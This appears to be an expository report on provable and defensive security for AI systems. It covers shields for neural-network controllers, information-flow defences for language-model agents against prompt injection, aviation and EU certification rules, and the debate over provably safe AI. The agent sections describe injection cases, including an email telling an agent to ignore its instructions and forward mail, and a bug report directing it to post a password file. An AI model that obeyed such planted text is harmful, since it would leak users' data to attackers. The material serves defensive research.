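The shield calculates where the car would be after half a second of the network's chosen acceleration. If that state is safe, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it brakes fully.

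| Distance and speed now | Network's choice | Half a second later | Distance needed to stop | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m, 20 m/s | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 39.75 m, 21 m/s | 44.1 m | Brake fully |
| 50 m, 20 m/s | Keep the same speed | 40 m, 20 m/s | 40 m | Allow |
| 40 m, 20 m/s | Keep the same speed | 30 m, 20 m/s | 40 m | Brake fully |

In the last row, half a second of full braking leaves the car travelling at 17.5 m/s, 30.625 metres from the wall, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop. Each metre of full braking shortens the stopping distance by a metre, so braking from a safe state always leads to another safe state. A car that starts in a safe state therefore never hits the wall, whatever the network outputs. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds for a network of any size.

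The shield does depend on the brakes and the sensors. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the car in the last row needs 50 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 9 m/s. If a second neural network estimates the distance from a camera image, an attacker who fools that network also defeats the shield.

### Agents that read hostile text

A language-model agent is a model that can call tools, such as programs that read files or send email. In the usual design, the model chooses a tool, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing again. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox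 to an attacker.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into web forms. Engineers solved SQL injection by setting the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, rather than by getting better at recognizing malicious text. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so the separation has to happen outside the model.

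Training a model to resist injections reduces the number of successful attacks but doesn't put a limit on them. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

No simple formula defines safe text, but a builder can specify which tools an agent may call, whose data each call may use, and who may receive the result.

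### CaMeL step by step

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, which builds on Simon Willison's idea of dividing an agent's work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short Python program to carry out the request. It never sees the emails, files or web pages involved.
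2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable.
3. When the program needs to make sense of some text, it passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from several others inherits all their restrictions.
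5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their records against a security policy.

For the request about the project, the program might be:

```
emails = search_emails("Project X")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these", emails)
send_email(to="manager@example.com", body=summary)
```

The privileged model finishes writing this program before the interpreter opens the hostile email. The quarantined model may then follow the hidden instruction, but it can't send anything. The program contains a single call to the email tool, with a recipient that the attacker can't change, so at worst the manager receives a false summary.

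A fixed program is not enough when the recipient also comes from untrusted data. Suppose the user asks the agent to send confidential notes to whoever requested them by email. The program has to extract the address from an email, and an attacker can send an email containing their own address. The notes would then go to the attacker, even though every call is part of the original plan. A policy that allows the notes to be sent only to people on a list of permitted readers would prevent this. It would also block a legitimate request from a new colleague who isn't on the list yet.

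CaMeL is designed to guarantee limits on which actions can happen and where data can go. It doesn't guarantee that a summary is true or that the policy expresses what the user wants.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. Testers plant hostile instructions in the data that the agent reads. Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent using the CaMeL defense originally completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The defended agent used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended one.

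Later evaluations found a larger drop in task completion. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% of them without policy checks and 37.5% with them. Across two models, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without the checks and none of 588 with them. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. These studies used different setups from the original, so some of the drop may come from the models or adaptations.

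Planning in advance makes tasks harder to complete even without a policy, because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before anyone has seen it. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, using five models. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models may therefore reduce this loss, though they can't complete tasks that a policy forbids.

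The perfect security scores are weaker evidence than they seem. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with no added defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the model may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks than those in the benchmark. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses a more demanding test for its own tool-call checks. The test inserts the attacker's tool call into the agent's actions, as if the model were fully compromised, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive an injection is.

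Attackers can also adapt to the checks. Narisetty and colleagues tested this against Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against a set of rules. With a small open model, Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used only one handwritten attack template, so a better attack might succeed more often.

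### Tracking labels while the agent works

CaMeL's planner can't read the data, which is a limitation when the next step depends on an email's contents. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one tool call at a time. FIDES uses information-flow control, an older security technique that attaches labels to data and updates them as the data moves.

Each piece of data has an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers. A result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and only people who may read all its sources may read it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex's agent reads an email from Priya containing sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't supposed to know them yet. The permitted readers of a reply based on both emails are

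{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking Alex.

If the planner reads untrusted text, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential tools. FIDES can avoid this by storing the text in a variable and asking a quarantined model a narrow question about it. Suppose the user wants the agent to add a meeting to the calendar if someone has requested one by email. The quarantined model checks the email for a request and returns only yes or no to the planner. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. A hostile email could still create a false meeting, but the planner would not see any instruction in the email to forward a file.

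Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and the number of successful attacks in a separate test.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

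The policies alone stopped the attacks, but they cut the average completion rate across the four environments from 84% to 42%. FIDES raised it to 50%. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

The attack counts come from a manual review. AgentDojo itself counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies. The researchers excluded attacks that the benchmark had misjudged, actions that their policies allowed, and attacks that only changed the wording of an answer, though someone who receives a false answer may consider that last kind harmful.

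### Simpler designs for narrower agents

Many products don't need an agent that can attempt any task. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs that give up some generality. Their common principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Five of the designs mainly concern data from third parties:

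| Pattern | How it works | What hostile data can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing to the model's choices |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for its own document wrong |
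| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles untrusted text only through variables it can't read | Change the values in those variables |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program processes |

The sixth removes the user's own prompt from the model's context once the model has acted on it.

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, an injection in a hostile file can at most cause that file to be counted as an invoice. The file's author could do the same by writing a fake invoice, so the injection gives the author no new power.

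### Leaks in the tracking

Labels protect data only if the software updates them correctly in every case. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL doesn't always do so. In one of their examples, a program is supposed to keep a bank balance secret. In outline, it does the following:

1. Set two variables, A and B, to true.
2. If the balance is above a certain limit, set A to false.
3. If A is true, set B to false.
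4. If B is true, send an email to an outsider.

If the balance is high, the second step sets A to false and labels it secret. The program then skips the change to B, so B stays true and keeps its public label. The policy check finds nothing labeled secret and allows the email, which reveals that the balance is high. An attacker who controls only the data can't write this program, but the check is supposed to work for any program the planner writes.

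CaMeL also retries failed programs, but its tracking does not cover the retry loop. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one yes-or-no answer about it. Twenty such answers can identify any whole-number balance up to about a million.

Garby and colleagues designed a programming language, LLMbda, to rule out such errors. They proved in Lean that untrusted data can't influence trusted results unless the program explicitly permits it. The theorem doesn't cover what someone might learn from whether a program finishes. The proof covers the actual interpreter that calls the language model, so the guarantee applies to the software that runs. An agent written in LLMbda and using GPT-5.2 completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies.

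Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded across three models. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can show that the instructions came from a file, but not whether the bill is genuine. To complete such tasks, the planner may mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted in advance. Without this option, the agent blocked every attack in tests with two other models, but its completion rate with one of them fell from 75% to 62.5%.

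### When agents call other agents

Protecting each agent separately may not protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinates a second that reads a database and a third that sends messages. All three used CaMeL without additional policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

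The database agent and the coordinator both treated this text as data, and their programs didn't change. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats whatever the coordinator writes as its user's instructions, so its privileged model read the attacker's text and added an email to its program. Each agent followed its own plan, but the applicants' data still reached the attacker.

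The solution is to send instructions and data separately. In the revised system, the coordinator writes an instruction such as "send the attached text to the attached recipient" and passes the text and the recipient in variables that the messaging agent's planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and never with the revised system. The revision lowered the completion rate for professional tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

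### Early products

Companies began to offer these controls in 2026, mostly as experiments. In May, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it on an agent that sorts bug reports. A public report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The model follows the instruction and reads the file, but the framework labels the contents private and stops the agent from posting them publicly. The framework would also block an attempt to overwrite a file, because the agent has read untrusted text.

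GitHub has added experimental labels to the server through which agents read its repositories, and experimental policy checks to its Copilot command-line assistant. The checks don't yet cover every tool. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, Gemini combines trained classifiers that look for injections with fixed rules, outside the model, that restrict which links it can open or send data to. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third among priorities for AI security, and formal verification ninth.

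The system's security also depends on the labels being correct. If a developer forgets to label a tool, Microsoft's framework treats the tool's data as trusted and public, so one omission can let an injection through. Narisetty and colleagues point out that labels are also wrong from the start if a user pastes an attacker's text into a request, because these systems trust what the user writes.

When a policy blocks an action, Microsoft's framework can ask the user to approve it. This lets some otherwise blocked tasks finish, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions. An attacker who can't get past the policy can still try to produce a request that looks routine enough to approve.

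## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

Before a company can sell an aircraft, an authority has to certify it. The authority accepts an argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft is safe enough for a stated use. A proof about a neural network can support only part of that argument.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has considered in some detail what role proofs should play. In a paper for authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) recommends evidence proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. It suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for, how they chose the data, how they verified the model's robustness, and how they will detect attacks after deployment.

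EASA applies the same principle to AI-based tools. A tool may not need its own approval if something else fully and independently checks its output. This would be a reason to prefer verifiers that produce checkable proofs.

### Why the usual software evidence doesn't work

Developers of aircraft software normally show that each part of the code serves a requirement and that their tests have exercised all of it. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains why neither kind of evidence means much for a neural network. No line of code or weight corresponds to a particular requirement. The code is mostly loops that multiply and add, so a few test inputs can run every line without revealing that the training data lacked some situation.

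The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for "learning assurance". Engineers usually draw software development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how EASA adds phases for training and verifying the model, which turns the V into a W. Applicants have to give numerical bounds on how well the model generalizes, verify it against a formal specification, and show that it behaves acceptably throughout its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work.

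Cofer, who works at the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, separates three properties that this evidence should cover:

- Generalization concerns inputs inside the domain that lie between the training examples.
- Stability concerns small changes around those examples, including adversarial ones.
- Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the domain.

Cofer uses "stability" for what machine-learning researchers usually call robustness. In an aviation document, "robust" may therefore describe how a network handles extreme conditions rather than how it resists an attacker.

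### The ForMuLA study

In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint study, Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance, or ForMuLA. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the study tested formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a mistake is less immediately dangerous than one in a flight control system.

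Collins also contributed three such networks to the VNN-COMP verification competition. They read measurements from a series of time steps and return a single number, the estimated life. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property for them:

| Property | Inputs covered | What the estimate must do |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Changes of 5% to 40% to between 2 and 16 input values | Stay close to the original estimate |
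| Monotonicity | Shifts of 5% to 20% in a sequence of readings | Move in the expected direction |
| If-then rule | Every combination of readings within stated ranges | Stay within an expected range |

An if-then rule might require that readings typical of a badly worn bearing never produce a long estimated life. Like the control rules for ACAS Xu, this rule covers a whole type of situation.

The original stability and monotonicity requirements were global, applying to every input the estimator might receive. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2023) replaced them with local properties around the points of a test dataset, which were easier to check. The method combined abstract interpretation, the family of techniques that includes bound propagation, with simulations that searched for counterexamples.

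The proofs then cover only the regions around those points, so the applicant also has to show that the points represent the operational domain, which is a statistical claim. Kirov and colleagues did not calculate how much the replacement could miss, leaving that for future work.

The perturbation sets also suit faulty sensors better than attackers. Even if every robustness property were proved, the proofs would not cover an attacker who could alter more than 16 values.

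EASA concluded in a study that formal methods can help show stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives. The study didn't recommend particular tools, and it found that the methods need to scale better. It therefore supports proof as one way to meet some objectives but doesn't require it.

Verification can also be useful when it fails to prove a property. Cofer describes how the verifier Marabou was used to analyse a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The network always turned the aircraft away from another one flying dangerously close (less than 2,750 metres away) in the same direction. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Full code coverage would not have revealed this unintended behaviour.

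### Which networks could be approved first

Aviation developers grade software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Cofer proposed starting with two groups of networks.

The first group contains level D networks, whose failure would have only minor effects. Developers could test these as black boxes, with some added information about the training data, architecture and operational domain, and would not need proofs.

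The second group contains simple networks, which could qualify even at level A, the strictest level. Such a network would have a few numerical inputs with known ranges, and its developers would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour. The proposal would not require a formal proof, because developers could instead use ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Cofer did not expect complex networks, such as those that interpret camera images, to meet these objectives yet.

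Dense testing can sometimes amount to a proof. Suppose a network has three inputs, and ordinary software rounds each one to the nearest of 100 values before the network receives it. The network can then receive only a million combinations, and a computer can test them all. Cofer lists this rounding among the available techniques for simple systems. It doesn't work for images, which have far too many combinations.

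Another listed technique is a run-time safeguard such as the Simplex architecture. In one demonstration, a monitor compared the planned path with another aircraft's predicted path and could switch to a backup planner. The argument for approval can then rest partly on the monitor and the backup planner.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

EASA's most detailed guidance is a series of concept papers. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or make decisions under human oversight. In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue that adds advanced automation with little or no human involvement. The proposal also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

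These papers are guidance, but they can become binding for a particular product. EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0 reports that EASA already applies the first two papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for an individual project.

General rules are still at the proposal stage. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a set of proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

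A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has also been writing an industry standard since 2019. It will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The standard mainly prescribes a process. In the outline that Cofer presented in 2023, developers do the following:

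1. Define the operational domain, collect representative data and train the model.
2. Verify the trained model's generalization, stability and robustness.
3. Implement the model with conventional software methods.
4. Show that the implementation keeps the verified properties on the aircraft's own hardware.

The fourth step addresses the gap between the network that a verifier analyzes and the converted, rounded version that the aircraft runs.

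EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on information security for AI in aviation, also due at the end of 2026. Until these documents are final, developers have no settled standard for how well a network must resist deliberate attack.

### ISO standards and the NIST taxonomy

International standards go somewhat further in naming formal methods, but compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reports that three documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems: ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 is entirely about using formal methods to assess robustness.

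Fink and colleagues describe the workflow that these documents recommend for writing a specification. A safety engineer might begin with the requirement that a machine never overheat. A control engineer turns this into a limit, such as 60°C, and a specialist in formal methods writes the limit as a formula that a verifier can read. The three often have to repeat the process because each field uses different terms and few control or safety engineers know formal methods.

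A recommendation allows other evidence, so a carmaker can follow ISO/PAS 8800 without proving anything about a large vision network. Some industries have even less guidance. Fink and colleagues note that IEC 61511, the safety standard for process industries such as chemical plants, doesn't yet cover neural networks in safety systems.

The 2025 taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST is also voluntary. They discuss formal verification and randomized smoothing as defences against adversarial examples, but warn about the computation these methods require and their limited scalability. The taxonomy sets no level of robustness to meet, so a company can use it to decide which attacks to consider but can't cite it as proof that a defence is sufficient.

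### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires resistance to attack in high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, adversarial examples and other attacks specific to AI. The article doesn't name prompt injection, though it is arguably an input designed to make a model fail.

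Article 15 doesn't define a perturbation set, set a minimum robust accuracy or require a proof. As evidence, a provider could offer a certificate, the results of attack tests or a description of how it monitors the system. Someone still has to judge whether the level of robustness is appropriate.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July. According to Leaseurope (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

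EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15, so aviation's own rules will cover the same concerns for aircraft. The amendment moves machinery towards a similar sector-based arrangement. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid overlapping requirements.

Technical standards are supposed to make "appropriate" more precise. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them for ten areas, including robustness and cybersecurity. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it fits the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider then follows the standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

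prEN 18282, on cybersecurity for AI systems, is the standard that most directly addresses hostile inputs. According to DIN, the German standards body, a June 2026 draft covers adversarial examples and gives "objective criteria" for judging whether a technical or organizational solution achieves a particular security goal. This wording leaves room for proofs and other kinds of evidence. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists the draft as not harmonized, with a public enquiry that began in May 2026.

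A standard for quality management, EN 18286, is further along. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) lists it as in force since 14 October. It covers how companies organize and document their work, while the standard for defending the model is still a draft. To speed up the remaining work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let drafts skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well.

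### Proofs, tests and documented processes

None of these documents makes a formal proof about a network compulsory in every case:

| Document | Legal force in December 2026 | Evidence that can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept papers | Guidance, binding through special conditions | A documented process with test results; proofs can meet some objectives |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | None yet, still a draft | A documented process with evidence about the trained and installed model |
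| ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Tests and analysis, with formal methods recommended for high-risk systems |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | Nothing to satisfy |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not yet applicable to high-risk systems | Any evidence that supports an "appropriate level" |
| prEN 18282 | None yet, still a draft | Technical or organizational measures that meet its criteria |

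*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that regulators use a statistical framework for certification instead of exact verification, partly on the grounds that exact verification is impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Verifiers have solved some problems on larger networks, including several on the image classifier VGG-16. The paper also makes a stronger objection, that exact verifiers need the network's weights, which a company may not want to give to an authority.

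Statistical tests require only the network's outputs. If a system passes about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, an authority can be 95% confident that its failure rate under the same conditions is at most one in a thousand. That may be good evidence about worn bearings, but it isn't good evidence about attacks, because an attacker looks for the rare failures.

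## Whether security by proof is attainable

Regulators don't require proofs about neural networks, but some researchers think they should, at least for the most powerful systems. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human experts at any task.

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check, and on the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, needs only 300 lines of code. People could let an untrusted AI write a program along with a proof that it obeys certain rules, check the proof with a small program they trust, and run the new program only if it passes. Tegmark and Omohundro would build the same check into hardware, so that a graphics processor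 or a DNA synthesizer would run only jobs that came with a valid proof.

They also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable enough attacker may find it. In practice, a property may be true even though nobody has managed to prove it. A computer has a finite number of states, so any true property of it has a proof in principle, even if the proof is just a list of every case, but that list may be far too long to write down. If the property is true, no attack exists, though people have less reason to be confident of that without a proof.

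*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how a system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the model. The proof can establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of showing that harm is impossible.

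AI has been compared with bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports careful calculation, but bridge engineers estimate failure rates and don't prove that a bridge will stand.

Both proposals depend on four premises:

1. Someone can write the specification.
2. The model of the world, or of the possible inputs, is adequate.
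3. Someone can find the proof.
4. The running system is the one in the proof.

### Writing the specification

Some useful specifications are easy to write. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a rule that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add requirements that synthesizers can't make certain pathogens and that AI chips work only in permitted places.

Specifying that a system must never cause harm is much harder. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot will never produce misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it out of context, so the harm may depend on what a user later does with an answer.

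Ordinary software has a similar problem. An engineer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory. But to prove that its requests will never trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's server, the engineer would need a description of every server the program might contact.

Engineers could specify something measurable in place of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a chatbot required to keep complaints below a certain number could do so by making complaints difficult to file.

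One suggestion is to specify the behaviour of a whole system instead of each part. For example, nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but a rule against collisions can be written using only positions and speeds. AI could also help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict.

They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. That is a fair reply to anyone who prefers those approaches, but it doesn't make the statement easier to write. Such a statement could plausibly be written for narrow rules about access, memory or movement, but nobody has a comparable specification of harm in general.

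### Modelling the world

Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical things. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that certain bugs would not make the code fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

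Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, a computer would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

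This is a strong objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's demand that biological designs be provably safe for humans. It is much weaker against a proof that a synthesizer refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, since the machine only has to compare sequences. But that proof would not cover a new pathogen that an attacker designed to avoid the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can take account of errors in the model. Suppose a system is provably safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The real system then stays safe with a probability of at least

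(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Someone still has to estimate ε, and an estimate from ordinary operation may be much too low if an attacker looks for situations where the model is wrong.

A model can also avoid predicting people's behaviour, for example by allowing a pedestrian to move in any direction up to a certain speed. The proof then covers every such movement. This makes the guarantee stronger, but a car that prepares for everyone on the pavement to run into the road may have to drive very slowly.

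Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then accurate enough models of the world must be possible. But the AI would need a model good enough for only one successful plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might try.

They recommend checking during operation whether the world model still fits the system's observations, and switching to a trusted backup if it doesn't. In the earlier example of the shielded car on a wet road, a monitor that detected the weaker braking early enough could have slowed the car.

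### Finding the proof

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon be able to prove properties of programs much faster than people. Since then, AI has become far better at writing formal proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days, supervised by one researcher. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents produced it in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

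Dickson had predicted that major AI support for verification would come only with superintelligence, if at all. He expected AI to help with theorem proving, but he thought that modelling the world and writing specifications were harder problems. The 2026 proofs don't solve those problems, because mathematicians had already stated both theorems precisely.

In both cases, the agents also had a published human argument to work from. Software often provides a similar starting point, because good programmers usually have a reason to believe that each part of a program works. They also divide large programs into small functions, which makes proofs easier to find. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a proof that is a string of 40 binary digits, for which there are 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. If the proof splits into two independent halves of 20 digits, there are only 2²⁰ + 2²⁰, or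 about two million.

Proofs about software can also hold up against real attackers. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites a US military research programme in which formally verified components such as seL4, the core of a small operating system, withstood sustained attacks by friendly hackers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The effort of writing such proofs has tended to grow steeply with system size, but AI could now change that. In *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, Dina (2026) reports that the London start-up Sequent has raised $2.2 million for an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

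Better provers help less with a large table of trained weights, for three reasons:

- There is usually no human argument to formalize, because training set the weights.
- A short proof may not exist, since verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. An AI might find a short proof that people have missed, but it can't shorten a proof that has to consider an enormous number of cases.
- The property is often false. When a proof about a program fails because of a bug, an engineer can correct the line responsible. An ordinary image classifier has adversarial examples near almost every photograph, so there is nothing to prove until someone changes or retrains it.

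Hatfield-Dodds considers even a network with a few billion weights far too large for formal verification tools. The billion-weight networks in *LipNeXt* have deterministic certificates, but only because their designers chose layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs. Most of the proof follows from the architecture, so no prover has to search for it in the trained weights.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect most powerful systems in use to run verified code instead of neural networks. Networks would discover methods during training, and verified code would then replace the networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted a Python program from it, and his team proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data.

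Tegmark calls this a toy example. He and Omohundro expect verified code to perform as well as the networks it replaces, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Nobody has turned a large language model into readable code that writes equally well.

### Matching the proof to the machine

A correct proof is useless if it describes a different system from the one in use. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a DNA synthesizer has the circuits described in its proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden changes. Knowing which model is answering over the internet is even harder. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept and which could create new security risks.

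A correct program can also fail because of the hardware it runs on. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, for example, a program accesses the same rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't cover such an attack.

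Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs to the hardware. Chips would detect tampering and erase their secret keys, so an attacker who opened one couldn't use it to approve forbidden programs. They acknowledge that attackers could deliberately trigger this defence to disable equipment, and that proving such a device can detect every physically possible attack is an unsolved challenge.

A company that lets people use its model remotely could combine a safety proof about the model's weights with a cryptographic proof that each answer came from those weights. Ammann mentions related techniques but says they need further work before a regulator or customer can rely on a proof from someone else.

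The difficulty depends on who needs to be convinced. A company can check that its own data centre runs the program its engineers verified, although it still has to trust its chips and other tools. Proving this to a foreign government with no access to the building is much harder.

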